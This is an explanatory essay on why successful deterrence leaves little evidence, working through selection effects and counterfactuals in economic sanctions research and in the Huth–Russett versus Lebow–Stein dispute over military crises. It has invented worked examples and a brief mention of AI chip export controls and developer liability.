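# How Deterrence Hides Its Own Success: Measuring Sanctions, Compute Controls and Liability for AI Developers

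## Why successful deterrence leaves little evidence

Deterrence means preventing an act by making those who might commit it expect a punishment that outweighs the gain. Criminal law, tax authorities, military alliances and governments that threaten to cut off trade all rely on it. In the 2020s it has also become part of governing artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that restrict exports of advanced chips prosecute smugglers. Some laws place duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and a developer whose system causes harm may have to pay damages.

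Violations and their outcomes are a misleading measure of whether such threats work, because enforcement records omit most of the successes. When a threat deters everyone, nobody breaks the rule and officials open no file, whereas each violation they discover produces one. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of crediting a rule when people refrain from something they never wanted to do.

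### The basic terms

Deterring someone means keeping them from doing something they might want to do, whereas compelling someone means making them do something they might not want to do. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Army, makes this distinction and describes a broad use of "deterrence" that covers threats of economic sanctions or diplomatic exclusion as well as military force. A law with a penalty is an everyday example of deterrence. It is a standing threat, meaning a punishment announced in advance for anyone who commits a given act.

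Denial prevents an act by withholding the means to do it, whatever the actor expects. A locked medicine cabinet stops a thief who has never heard of the penalty for theft. Strategists use the word inconsistently, and *Legacies Worth Considering* (Zilincik, 2026) traces two traditions. Writers on coercion, whose ideas developed around nuclear weapons, treat denial as a way to change an adversary's mind by frustrating its aims. The phrase "deterrence by denial" comes from them. Writers on control draw on naval strategy and use the word for a limit on what the adversary can do, which is useful even if it changes nobody's mind. Anyone measuring the effect of a threat has to separate deterrence from denial in the second sense, because if a would-be violator could not get the means, the threat of punishment did not cause the restraint.

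A threat can also act at different moments. General deterrence is the effect of a standing threat on actors who therefore never begin the forbidden act. Immediate deterrence is the effect of a threat issued after an actor has already made a challenge, such as moving troops to a border. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, points out that immediate deterrence arises only after general deterrence has failed, so a collection of crises contains none of general deterrence's successes. Criminologists use similar terms for a different distinction. In their usage, general deterrence is the effect of legal punishment on the public, and specific deterrence is its effect on the people punished. Stafford and Warr (1993) set out to revise this usage in *Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*.

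The distortion Fearon describes is a selection effect, because the choices that put a case on record also influence its outcome. Doctors who see only patients for whom the standard drug has failed will underestimate how well it works. Enforcement has a similar problem. Suppose every violator faces a fine of 100, and everybody believes it will be imposed. A person who would gain 60 from the violation is deterred, while a person who would gain 150 goes ahead and pays. Officials who then study the people they fined will see only those for whom the violation was worth the fine, and will find that fining them changed little. The few who do give in afterwards will mostly be people who had thought the punishment was a bluff or underestimated how much it would hurt them. *Selection Problems*, a short teaching page from Game Theory 101, applies this reasoning to economic sanctions: where they would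 be most effective, the target gives way before anyone imposes them, so the sanctions researchers observe are typically weaker than the average sanction a government might have imposed.

A claim that a rule or threat prevented something depends on what would have happened without it, and it is easy to choose the wrong counterfactual. Baldwin argues in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that the right comparison is with the future that would follow if a government took no action or a different one, not with the state of affairs on the day it decides. His example is the partial grain embargo that the United States imposed in response to the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States had already agreed to sell the Soviet Union 25 million tons of grain during 1980, so "doing nothing" about grain, as some critics preferred, would have meant going ahead with the largest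 Russian grain deal on record. In that case a signed agreement showed what the alternative was, but there is no such record of the violations people would commit if a law did not exist.

### Two worlds with the same record

An example shows how much the missing counterfactual matters. A rule applies to 100 actors. Ten violate it, the authorities catch and punish all ten, and two then give in. The success rate among the punished cases is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Published success rates for economic sanctions are often of this kind.

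All of this could be true in two different worlds. In world A, another 30 actors wanted to violate the rule but held back because they feared the punishment. In world B, those 30 never wanted to violate it.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Actors who violate, all of them punished | 10 | 10 |
| Violators who give in after punishment | 2 | 2 |
| Actors who wanted to violate but feared punishment | 30 | 0 |
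| Actors who never wanted to violate | 60 | 90 |
| Violations there would have been without the rule | 40 | 10 |
| Success rate among punished cases | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Compliance rate | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Violations that the rule stopped or reversed | 32 of 40 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

An official with the complete enforcement file could not tell whether the threat of penalties had prevented violations or nobody had wanted to commit any. The two cases differ only in what people wanted and what they would have done without the threat, and no enforcement agency records either.

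Let D be the number of actors whom the threat held back. The rule then stopped or reversed D + 2 violations out of D + 10. Since 90 actors complied, D could be anything from 0 to 90, and the true share could be anything from 20% to 92%. Even the lower figure assumes that the threat provoked nobody, and Mazarr and colleagues warn that threat-based strategies can bring on the conflicts they are meant to avoid. The file would look the same if D were 0 and five of the ten violators had acted only because of the threat. In that case, the rule would have increased the number of violations from five to eight, even after the two reversals.

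In world A, then, success per punished case badly understates deterrence, and it can even fall when deterrence improves. Suppose the government there doubles the penalty and five of the ten violators now comply, including the two who would have given in once punished. The rule now stops more violations than before, 35 of 40 (87.5%), but the recorded success rate drops from 20% to zero out of five. Punishment may also affect those who suffer it differently from those who only hear about it. According to *Deterrence*, a chapter in a series on criminal justice reform, there are sound reasons to suspect that the experience of punishment might increase later offending. A penalty could therefore fail with nearly everyone who receives it and still deter many others.

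The compliance rate, by contrast, overstates the rule's effect. A minister who credits the rule for the full 90% compliance overcounts by 60 actors in world A and by all 90 in world B. The rate also depends on who is counted. Extending the rule to 900 more actors who have no interest in the forbidden act raises compliance to 990 out of 1,000, or 99%, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

Researchers also have difficulty deciding which cases to count. Baldwin defines selection bias as inference from a nonrandom sample that does not represent the universe of cases behind it, and shows how hard it is to define that universe. For economic sanctions, he lists five plausible candidates. The narrowest includes only cases where a government used or threatened sanctions, and the widest includes every international interaction where a government could have considered trying to influence another.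 A critic can allege bias in any of the five, and Baldwin sees no obvious place to stop.

The biases also run in different directions. If governments impose sanctions mainly where they expect them to succeed, the measured success rate will be too high. Baldwin finds this somewhat plausible but doubts that it matters as much as critics think, because a government may sensibly impose sanctions with poor prospects when the alternatives look worse. Researchers also often leave out routine trade negotiations, where sanctions are most likely to succeed, and this lowers the measured rate. Baldwin allows that the different biases may tend to cancel out. To correct for selection, researchers therefore have to work out which choices put the cases on record and whether those choices raise or lower the rate, rather than just adding a few points.

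### Reading a record with few violations

A rule may have few recorded violations because the threat of punishment deterred people, because they were never tempted to break it, or because they broke it without getting caught.

Worlds A and B illustrate fear of punishment and absence of temptation, and both assume that the authorities catch every violator. To allow for hidden violations, suppose instead that 40 of the 100 actors violate the rule and the authorities discover ten of them, a detection rate (the share of actual violations discovered) of 25%. They punish these ten, and two give in. The file again contains ten violations, 90 apparent compliers and a success rate of 20%. In fact, only 60 actors complied, and only two of the 40 violators, or 5%, gave in. Tax authorities can estimate what they miss by inspecting people at random, but many other regulators have no such check.

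In practice, the line between fear and absence of temptation is less sharp than in the table. People avoid a forbidden act because they would not gain from it, because they think it wrong, or because it has never occurred to them. Others cannot get the means, which is an effect of denial. Governments also often combine threats with offers. When the United States tries to keep a state from developing nuclear weapons, Mazarr and colleagues observe, it threatens consequences but also offers benefits and assurances that may reduce the state's desire for such weapons. If the state holds back, the threat, the offer or both may be the reason. Someone may also have two reasons for restraint, each sufficient alone. By the counterfactual standard, the threat then gets no credit even if that person feared the penalty, because they would have behaved the same way without it.

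All three explanations can hold at once for different actors under the same rule. It follows that two common arguments are invalid.

An absence of violations shows that a rule works only if everyone who complied was tempted to break it and everyone who seems to have complied really did. A law forbidding small towns to build aircraft carriers would never be broken, because no small town would build one anyway. A record containing only failures doesn't show that a rule fails, either. Successful general deterrence leaves no case to record, so we should expect such a record under a good rule as well as a bad one. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Ten violations and two reversals are equally likely in world A and world B, so they are not evidence either way.

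A statistical study that fails to reject the hypothesis of no effect does not prove that the hypothesis is correct. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) recounts that commentators on capital punishment often contrast studies that claim a significant deterrent effect with studies that find none, and that some take the latter as showing that no effect exists.

### Why a claim of deterrence needs a test

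A problem with the selection argument is that if success leaves no trace, defenders of almost any rule can explain away almost any record. When there are few violations, they can say that the threat works, and when there are many, that it needs to be stronger and that there would have been more without it. Opponents can likewise attribute all compliance to lack of interest. The National Research Council notes that some people find it self-evident that the death penalty deters, while others find it equally self-evident that it does not.

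A claim of deterrence therefore needs a prediction that could prove false and that the rival explanations do not share. The three situations in the example produce identical records, but changing the threat or looking harder would distinguish them. If the government suspended the rule, and the actors believed the suspension was real, violations would rise from 10 to 40 in world A but stay at 10 in world B. Random inspections would find nothing new in either world, but would begin to expose the other 30 violators in the version with hidden violations. The prediction has to come before the result, because someone who waits for the result can usually find a story in which the threat was effective all along.

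Governments seldom suspend a rule to see what happens, so researchers look for weaker tests. One test compares people with different beliefs about punishment. If fear of punishment restrains crime, people who think punishment is likely and costly should offend less. According to *Criminal Deterrence Research*, surveys find, with few exceptions, that self-reported criminality is lower among people who perceive higher risks and costs of sanctions. Because respondents report their own offences, the surveys can also include crimes that never entered official records.

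This is evidence for deterrence, though not conclusive. Someone who has shoplifted for years without getting caught has good reason to think the risk is low, so the offending may have shaped the belief rather than the reverse. A researcher can reduce this problem by asking about beliefs first and recording behaviour later, or by finding a change in the threat that the offenders did not cause. A study may also be too small to detect deterrence. If a threat holds back three people in every thousand, a survey of two hundred will probably miss the effect, and finding no effect would be only weak evidence that the threat doesn't work.

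## Economic sanctions: do threats succeed before sanctions are imposed?

Most research on economic sanctions has studied those that governments actually imposed, and has found low success rates. The best-known estimate comes from the second edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), in which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott surveyed sanctions from the First World War to 1990. They put the success rate at 34% overall and 24% for sanctions imposed after 1973. The political scientist Robert Pape later lowered the overall figure to about 5%.

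A sanctions dispute has two stages. In the threat stage, one government (the sender) demands that another (the target) change a policy, and threatens to restrict trade, aid or finance if it refuses. The imposition stage begins when the sanctions take effect. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, found that only five of the 116 cases in the Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott data ended at the threat stage. If targets often give in to a threat alone, the low success rates reported for sanctions leave out many successes.

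### How researchers arrived at 34% and 5%

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so a case needed at least a 3 on both. Pape counted 40 successes among their 115 distinct cases. The published success rate of 34% counts a few cases twice.

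Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted only five of the 40 cases as successes. He required that the target concede a significant part of the demand, that the threat or the sanctions come before the concession, and that no other explanation be more credible. He concluded that force had decided the outcome in 18 cases. For example, India's army conquered the princely state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948, and Pape saw little role for the economic blockade. He found no real concession in eight cases, classed six as ordinary trade disputes, and could not separate the effect of sanctions from that of other pressure in three. Elliott and Pape continued the argument in *International Security*, where Pape published *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

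Pape argues that researchers credited sanctions with concessions that had another cause, while the selection argument is that they missed concessions that sanctions did cause. Both could be true of the same dataset, as the five threat-stage cases illustrate. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott scored four of them as complete successes, which Drezner takes as a sign that threats do better than imposed sanctions. But Pape attributes two of those four successes, in the League of Nations' disputes with Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925, to military threats. The League's council had rejected sanctions against Greece in favour of a show of naval force.

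Five cases are too few to settle anything, but such cases are hard to find. A target that gives in would rather hide it from its own public and other governments. A sender may also keep quiet, either to preserve its victory or to hide that it backed down. Many security disputes are short and leave only classified documents. A more thorough search can change the results considerably. For Russia in the 1990s, a list kept by the institute behind the Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott data contained five cases of imposed sanctions, with a success rate of 40%. Drezner's own search for the same period found 39 Russian threats and sanctions, of which 59% succeeded.

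### The bargaining model

Bargaining models explain why threats might succeed before sanctions are imposed. Sanctions reduce trade for both sides. If a target would rather concede than live under sanctions, and knows that the sender will impose them, it concedes at once, because waiting would only lose it trade. A target that would rather live under sanctions than concede will refuse. A sender that knows this has no reason to threaten it, since the sender would have to either back down or lose trade to sanctions that change nothing. If both governments know each other's preferences and can divide the disputed issue as finely as they like, every threat succeeds and no government imposes sanctions.

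Governments do impose sanctions, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. An earlier model by Drezner assumes that the demand is all or nothing and that the two governments expect to clash again, so each fears that conceding now will weaken it next time. Several other models assume that the sender does not know how much the target is willing to bear. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) sets out and tests one of these, an unpublished but widely cited model by T. Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers.

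The game starts after the sender threatens sanctions. The target then gives in or holds out. If it holds out, the sender backs down or imposes sanctions. If the sender imposes them, the target gives in or stands firm. Targets can be weak or tough, and the sender cannot tell which it faces. The table gives invented payoffs that fit the model, and a higher number is better for that player.

| Outcome | Sender | Weak target | Tough target |
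|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in to the threat | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Target holds out, sender backs down | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| Sender imposes sanctions, target then gives in | 80 | −30 | −30 |
| Sender imposes sanctions, target stands firm | −40 | −70 | 50 |

A tough target always refuses, because even under full sanctions refusing leaves it with 50, while giving in leaves it with 0. A weak target would give in once sanctions began, since it would end up with −30 rather than −70. It may still resist the threat, hoping that the sender will mistake it for a tough target and back down.

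Neither the weak target nor the sender can follow a fixed rule. If every weak target gave in at once, the sender would know that any target that held out was tough, and would never impose sanctions. Weak targets could then safely hold out. In equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own strategy, some weak targets hold out and the sender carries out some of its failed threats.

Let p be the share of targets that are weak. The demand is worth g to the sender, full sanctions would cost it c, and it pays only a fraction b of that cost if the target soon gives in. A weak target then holds out with probability

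h = c(1 − p) / [p(g − bc)].

For a weak target, getting its way is worth v, full sanctions cost k, and it pays a fraction a of that cost if it gives in soon after they begin. The sender carries out a failed threat with probability

q = v / (v + ak).

The payoffs in the table correspond to g = 100, c = 40, b = 0.5 and, for the weak target, v = 30, k = 100 and a = 0.3. If half of all targets are weak, h and q both equal one half.

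Now suppose the sender makes 200 threats, 100 of them to weak targets. Fifty weak targets give in. The other 150 targets hold out, and the sender sanctions 75 of them, including 25 weak targets that then give in. It drops its threats against the remaining 75. The policy worked 75 times out of 200, or 37.5%, and two thirds of the successes came before any sanctions. A researcher who saw only the imposed sanctions would count 25 successes in 75 cases, or 33%.

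In this example, imposed sanctions still have a higher success rate (33%) than threats (50 of 200, or 25%). Half of the weak targets resist a threat but none resists sanctions, which outweighs the larger share of tough targets among those sanctioned. The model therefore explains why many successes come early, but it doesn't require threats to be more likely to work than sanctions.

### Drezner's 195 disputes

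To test the selection argument, Drezner needed disputes in which threats were recorded even when they worked. He found them in three areas where US law sets a formal procedure for threatening sanctions. The trade cases, from 1975 to 1994, fall under Section 301, a provision the United States uses to press other countries to lower trade barriers. In the labour cases, the United States threatened to withdraw tariff preferences from developing countries that violated core labour standards. The environmental cases concern other countries' environmental rules, such as those for fishing. Other scholars had already collected and scored all three sets, and they counted a success only if the target changed its policy and carried out the change.

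The United States imposed no sanctions in 135 of the 195 disputes, and 90 of these (66.7%) ended in significant concessions. It imposed sanctions in the other 60, and 25 of those (41.7%) succeeded. A gap this large would arise less than one time in a thousand if the two groups had the same underlying success rate. Drezner concludes that selection effects are present and that scholars have underrated sanctions, though he calls the findings "hardly conclusive".

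The comparison is flawed because Drezner's threat-stage group leaves out the 60 threats that failed and led to sanctions, though it does include 45 failed threats that the United States never carried out. Leaving out failures inflates the group's success rate. If a sender carried out every threat that failed, the only disputes ending at the threat stage would be those where the target gave in. The success rate for that group would then be 100%, even if only one target in fifty had given in.

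A fairer measure of how well threats work is the number of successes divided by the number of all threats. This assumes that each of the 60 imposed sanctions began with a threat, which is reasonable for laws with a formal threat procedure. The percentages for all threats in the table below are calculated from Drezner's counts.

| | Trade | Labour | Environment | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 86 | 33 | 76 | 195 |
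| Target gave in to the threat | 40 | 15 | 35 | 90 |
| Threat failed, no sanctions followed | 31 | 11 | 3 | 45 |
| United States imposed sanctions | 15 | 7 | 38 | 60 |
| Target gave in after imposition | 5 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Success where the dispute ended at the threat stage | 56% | 58% | 92% | 67% |
| Success of all threats | 47% | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Success of imposed sanctions | 33% | 0% | 53% | 42% |
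| Total success, both stages | 52% | 45% | 72% | 59% |

Counted this way, threats worked 46% of the time and imposed sanctions 42%. With only 60 imposed sanctions, a difference of that size could easily be chance. But in the environmental cases, threats worked 46% of the time and sanctions 53%. Drezner reports a 92% success rate for threats in those cases because the United States carried out 38 of its 41 failed threats, which removed nearly all the failures from the threat-stage group.

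Some of the environmental targets also seem to have waited to see whether the threat was serious. According to Elizabeth DeSombre, who assembled the cases, many changed their behaviour within a few days after sanctions were imposed. A delay of a few days can therefore determine whether a concession is counted at the threat stage or the imposition stage.

Judging sanctions only by the ones that governments impose is still misleading. Of the 195 disputes, 115 (59%) ended in success, against 42% for the imposed sanctions alone. Drezner's comparison is the right one for this purpose, because the total success rate is an average of the rates for disputes that ended before imposition and those that ended after it, weighted by their numbers. If the disputes that ended early did better, a record containing only imposed sanctions understates how often the policy succeeds. However, Drezner's figures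 do not establish that a target is more likely to give in to a threat than to sanctions.

It is unclear how closely Drezner's cases resemble those that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott studied. Pape excludes trade disputes. He argues that the target in a trade dispute picks the option that leaves it richer, whereas the target of political sanctions knows that conceding would make it richer and has to decide whether its political aims are worth the cost. Drezner answers that a demand to rewrite domestic law is also political, and that most demands in the older dataset were modest. His better reply is that harder demands would make both threats and imposed sanctions succeed less often, without changing the share of successes that come at the threat stage. That is reasonable, but his cases can't confirm it because they include no disputes over territory or war.

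### Threats that nobody carried out

*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a larger collection of cases that also covers security disputes. Of its 1,412 cases, 845 led to sanctions and 567 involved only threats. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi found the cases by searching newspaper indexes and news digests. They left out economic restrictions that came with no demand. They also left out standing threats that no country had yet tested, because counting every country that a US sanctions law might one day affect would greatly inflate the success rate.

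The success rate of sanctions policy in these cases ranges from about 27% to 56%, depending on what counts as success and whether the 388 cases whose outcome is unknown or still open are included. Under a strict definition, which requires the target to give in at least partly, there were 384 successes, or 27.2% of all cases and 37.5% of those with a known outcome. A looser definition also counts negotiated settlements, in which the sender usually gives something up too. It yields 576 successes, or 40.8% of all cases and 56.3% of those with a known outcome. Of these 576 successes, 262 (45%) came before sanctions were imposed and 314 came after.

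Morgan and Kobayashi followed 625 cases with a recorded threat and complete information through both stages, using the strict definition of success. The target gave in to the threat in 134 cases (21.4%). Senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining 491 cases, and 93 of those (32.6%) succeeded. Senders did not impose sanctions in the other 206. In total, senders got at least part of what they wanted in 227 of the 625 cases (36.3%, calculated from these counts).

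These figures show how much the choice of cases matters. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts, except for the rates for imposed sanctions, Drezner's 67%, and Morgan and Kobayashi's 21%. The last column repeats the invented example from the bargaining model.

| | Drezner | Morgan and Kobayashi | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 195 | 625 | 200 |
| Target gave in to the threat | 90 (46%) | 134 (21%) | 50 (25%) |
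| Failed threats never carried out | 45 | 206 | 75 |
| Imposed sanctions that succeeded | 25 of 60 (42%) | 93 of 285 (33%) | 25 of 75 (33%) |
| Success where the dispute ended at the threat stage | 67% | 39% | 40% |
| Success if unexecuted threats are ignored | 77% | 54% | 60% |
| Success of all threats, both stages | 59% | 36% | 38% |

In Morgan and Kobayashi's cases, imposed sanctions succeeded 33% of the time. Adding the threats that worked, which are the hidden successes in the selection argument, raises the success rate to 54%. Adding the 206 threats that failed and were never carried out lowers it to 36%. These hidden successes and failures nearly cancel out, so counting only imposed sanctions understates the policy's success rate by less than four percentage points. In Drezner's cases the gap is 17 points, because the United States made relatively few threats that failed and were never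 carried out.

Differences in how the two datasets selected threats may explain much of this gap. Drezner's threats came from one powerful government acting under formal procedures. Morgan and colleagues counted any statement that sanctions were possible, whether from a head of government or a single legislator, as long as it identified the behaviour at issue. Vague remarks of this kind seem less likely to change anything, and Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats succeeded more often when they stated clearly what the target had to do. Morgan and colleagues' dataset also counts each target as a separate case, so the United States' threats against countries that would not exempt Americans from prosecution at the International Criminal Court added 71 cases, more than a third of all non-trade cases from 2000 to 2005.

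The number of unexecuted threats is uncertain. Morgan and colleagues treated a case as over once a year had passed without further mention of the threat in the news. If the target had quietly conceded in that time, a success would look like an abandoned threat, making threats seem less effective than they are. Other threats may have been abandoned so discreetly that no newspaper reported them, and missing those failures would make threats seem more effective than they are.

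An empty threat might also do harm later, if other targets conclude that the sender is bluffing. Researchers have often assumed this without checking how targets respond to a sender's record, which Peterson set out to do in *Sending a Message*. In the bargaining model, the sender has to impose some sanctions that it expects to fail, because otherwise weak targets would have no reason to give in to later threats. A sanction that fails against its own target may therefore help persuade a different target to concede. A success rate calculated case by case misses any such effect.

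The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) extended the older survey to 174 case studies. *Post-Cold War sanctioning by the EU, the UN, and the US* (Weber and Schneider, 2022) describes a later dataset, merged and updated from several others, of 326 threatened and imposed sanctions from 1989 to 2015. Sanctions did not become more successful overall in that period. The European Union and the United Nations appeared to succeed more often than the United States, which used sanctions most.

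### Is bargaining the reason?

The invented example in the table looks a lot like Morgan and Kobayashi's data. The similarity is weak evidence for the bargaining model, because someone choosing the payoffs and the share of weak targets could match many different records.

Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, estimated two linked equations for the United States since 1945, one for whether it had sanctions on a given country in a given year and one for whether the sanctions succeeded. The estimated correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations was −0.85, on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that the unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to succeed. One would expect this if the easy targets had already given in.

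We would also expect this if sanctions were more common in bitter conflicts, which are hard to win by any means. Nooruddin's model has no threat stage, as Drezner points out, so it cannot distinguish a country that conceded to a threat from one that never had a dispute with the United States. The same ambiguity affects Nooruddin's finding that the United States was less likely to sanction countries that did more of their trade with it. Nooruddin suggests that such countries may give in to the threat of sanctions, but also that the United States may have been unwilling to disrupt valuable trade.

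Morgan and Kobayashi tested the bargaining model more directly, using predictions about how each side should respond to the other's costs and interests. Several of these predictions follow from the formulas above. For example, if sanctions would cost the sender more, h rises and more weak targets should hold out. Less obviously, the sender should be *less* likely to impose sanctions that would hurt the target badly. Weak targets especially fear such sanctions, so a target that holds out anyway is probably tough.

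| Prediction | Main result |
|---|---|
| Threats work more often when sanctions would cost the sender little | Supported at first, but no longer statistically significant after adding other variables |
| Threats work more often when the sender cares more about the issue | The opposite |
| The sender imposes sanctions more often when they would cost the target little | The opposite |
| The sender imposes sanctions more often when a weak target cares more about the issue | No significant effect |
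| Imposed sanctions work more often when they cost the sender a lot | No significant effect |
| Imposed sanctions work more often when the sender cares less about the issue | No significant effect; weak support in some further tests |

Leaving out trade disputes, counting negotiated settlements as successes and correcting for selection between the stages made little difference. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that the mechanism in Morgan's own model is not the one at work.

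Morgan and Kobayashi's measures are rough, and one of them weakens the case against the model. They could not observe how much a sender cared about an issue, so they assumed that it cared most about military action, territory and weapons supplies. They also classed these issues as especially important to the target. When threats over such issues fail more often, the reason may be that targets care more about these issues, and the analysis of threats did not separately measure the target's interest. Researchers estimated the costs of sanctions from press reports and histories, and Morgan and Kobayashi reduced those estimates to two categories.

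Other tests give the bargaining view more support. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, used an earlier version of the same data and ran 262,143 regressions, one for every combination of 18 possible influences on success. The two influences reliably associated with success for both threats and imposed sanctions were severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution. The study behind *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* also links the success of threats to high costs for the target. It finds that threats become more successful relative to imposed sanctions when the two governments are less uncertain about each other and when the sender's leaders would suffer more politically at home for backing down. Both patterns fit the idea that a weak target gives in early when it has little hope that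 a bluff will succeed. However, the study inferred uncertainty from countries' alliances and domestic pressure from how democratic they were, so its measures are as indirect as Morgan and Kobayashi's.

Morgan and Kobayashi offer a different account of why targets that fear sanctions may refuse to yield once sanctions begin. Governments impose sanctions by passing laws that require companies to stop trading, and the companies may comply, look for loopholes or break the law. Those that comply find new suppliers and customers. Most of the damage may therefore come in the first months, while businesses adjust, and lifting the sanctions later would not undo it.

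The weak target in the earlier table shows how this changes the decision. It lost 30 before giving in and would have lost 70 by standing firm. If 90 of the 100 in damage from sanctions came at the outset, giving in after imposition would leave it at −90, so it would do better to stand firm at −70. Such a target would rather concede to the threat than suffer any sanctions. It may still hold out at first because it doubts that the sender will enforce the law against its own companies. By the time it discovers that the enforcement is serious, it has already suffered most of the damage and has little to gain by conceding.

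## Military crises: why credible threats can appear to fail more often

In the sanctions cases, counting only disputes in which sanctions were imposed lowered the measured success rate. In military crises, selection can also make credible threats look less effective than threats the opponent doubts. The political scientist James Fearon reached this conclusion while trying to explain why two pairs of researchers who studied largely the same crises disagreed almost completely about how often deterrence worked.

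### One list of crises, two counts

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett compiled a list of 58 crises between 1885 and 1983. In each, one state (the challenger) threatened another (the protégé), and a third (the defender) threatened the challenger in response to protect the protégé. This is immediate deterrence because the challenge has already happened, and researchers call it "extended" because the defender is protecting another state. Huth and Russett judged that the defender's threat succeeded in 34 of the 58 (59%).

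Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable*, reviewed an earlier version of the list and 51 of the final 58 cases. They accepted only ten cases as deterrence encounters and found at most two successes. In one, the United States kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, though by threatening to suspend economic aid rather than to use force. In the other, Egypt held Israel back from attacking Syria in May 1967, but Israel attacked a few weeks later.

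Huth and Russett counted a crisis if some of the challenger's leaders were recommending or considering force and the state's actions or statements showed it. They counted the defender's threat as a failure if the challenger then used force that caused more than about 200 deaths, or if the defender made major concessions under the threat of force. Lebow and Stein objected that governments move troops for many reasons. They wanted other historical evidence, such as documents, that the challenger seriously intended to attack and the defender to resist. Huth and Russett (1990) replied in *Testing Deterrence Theory* that such documents are unavailable for some crises.

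| Crisis | Huth and Russett | Lebow and Stein |
|---|---|---|
| Germany threatens Czechoslovakia, 1938 | Failure, because Britain and France made large concessions | At first a partial success, later a failure |
| Iraq threatens Kuwait, 1961 | Success for Britain | Not a deterrence encounter, because Iraq was probably bluffing |
| Syria intervenes in Jordan, 1970 | Success for Israel, because deaths stayed below the threshold | Successful compellence, because Syria had already attacked |

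Huth and Russett accepted the same definition of extended immediate deterrence as Lebow and Stein, so both pairs believed they disagreed about how to apply it to particular cases. Huth and Russett thought their count supported the theory that governments respond rationally to threats, while Lebow and Stein thought theirs refuted it. Lebow and Stein argued that leaders with a strong motive to challenge a defender develop psychological biases that make them ignore or misread its warnings.

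Fearon traces part of the disagreement to the definition, which treats a crisis as a choice between attacking and not attacking, but governments in a crisis are also bargaining. At Munich in 1938, British and French threats helped dissuade Hitler from attacking Czechoslovakia immediately, but he still got much of what he wanted through their concessions. Lebow and Stein dropped many cases because they saw no sign that the challenger would have attacked if the defender had stayed silent. But a challenger that never planned to attack may still have hoped to frighten the protégé into concessions, and the defender's threat may have prevented them.

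### How challengers choose their crises

Fearon's main argument is that before a crisis begins, a government considering a challenge already has some idea whether the defender would fight. It also knows that its leaders would lose support at home if they made a threat and then backed down, which Fearon calls an audience cost. A government that expects resistance will therefore issue a challenge only if it wants the prize enough to accept a serious risk of war. Opportunists will issue challenges when they expect no resistance, because the risk seems low.

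When the defender then issues its threat, opportunists tend to withdraw even if they suspect a bluff, because they never meant to run much risk. Determined challengers took the threat into account when they decided to start the crisis, so they tend to press on even if they believe it, and only new information about the defender can change their minds.

Fearon (1994) models this formally in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*. If the defender concedes the disputed issue, its payoff is −a. The challenger knows only that the defender's payoff from war lies between −k and 0, with every value equally likely and k greater than a. The defender prefers fighting to conceding if its payoff from war is above −a, and the probability of this is a/k. As a/k rises, fewer challengers start a crisis, and those that do are at least as likely to attack after the defender's threat.

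If both governments knew each other's preferences exactly, every deterrent threat in this model would fail, because a challenger that knew the defender would fight would start a crisis only if it was ready for war itself. In the bargaining model of sanctions, full information made every threat succeed. The results differ because a government that threatens sanctions picks its own targets, whereas a defender in a military crisis responds to challengers that have picked it.

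### A firm defender with a poor record

Suppose that 100 potential challengers consider a defender that looks weak, and the same 100 consider one that looks firm. The numbers are invented.

| | Defender looks weak | Defender looks firm |
|---|---|---|
| Never challenge | 40 | 80 |
| Challenge | 60 | 20 |
| Withdraw when threatened | 40 | 5 |
| Attack | 20 | 15 |
| Success rate of the defender's threats | 40 of 60 (67%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

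The firm-looking defender suffers fewer attacks, 15 rather than 20, yet its threats have a much lower success rate. A researcher who studied only the crises would conclude that looking firm makes threats less effective. Selection can therefore lower a success rate and also reverse the apparent effect of credibility.

The reversal disappears if both defenders face the same challengers. Suppose the 15 states that attack the firm-looking defender would also attack the weak-looking one. Then only 15 of the 60 states that challenge the weak-looking defender would attack the firm-looking one. The firm-looking defender would have stopped 45 of the 60 (75%), whereas the weak-looking defender stopped 40 (67%). Fearon likewise expects a more credible threat to work better in any single crisis, all else being equal.

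Whether this reversal occurs depends on how many opportunists a firm reputation keeps away and how determined the remaining challengers are. If 15 of the 20 states that challenged the firm-looking defender had withdrawn, its success rate would have been 75%, and the crisis record would have correctly shown it succeeding more often than the weaker-looking defender.

The example also suggests how the two research teams could reach such different counts. Across both groups of crises, threats succeed in 45 of 80 cases (56%). Dropping the crises in which the defender's threat was hard to believe lowers the rate to 25%. Fearon argues that Lebow and Stein did something similar when they required serious intentions on both sides, and that their low success rate is what one would expect from rational governments.

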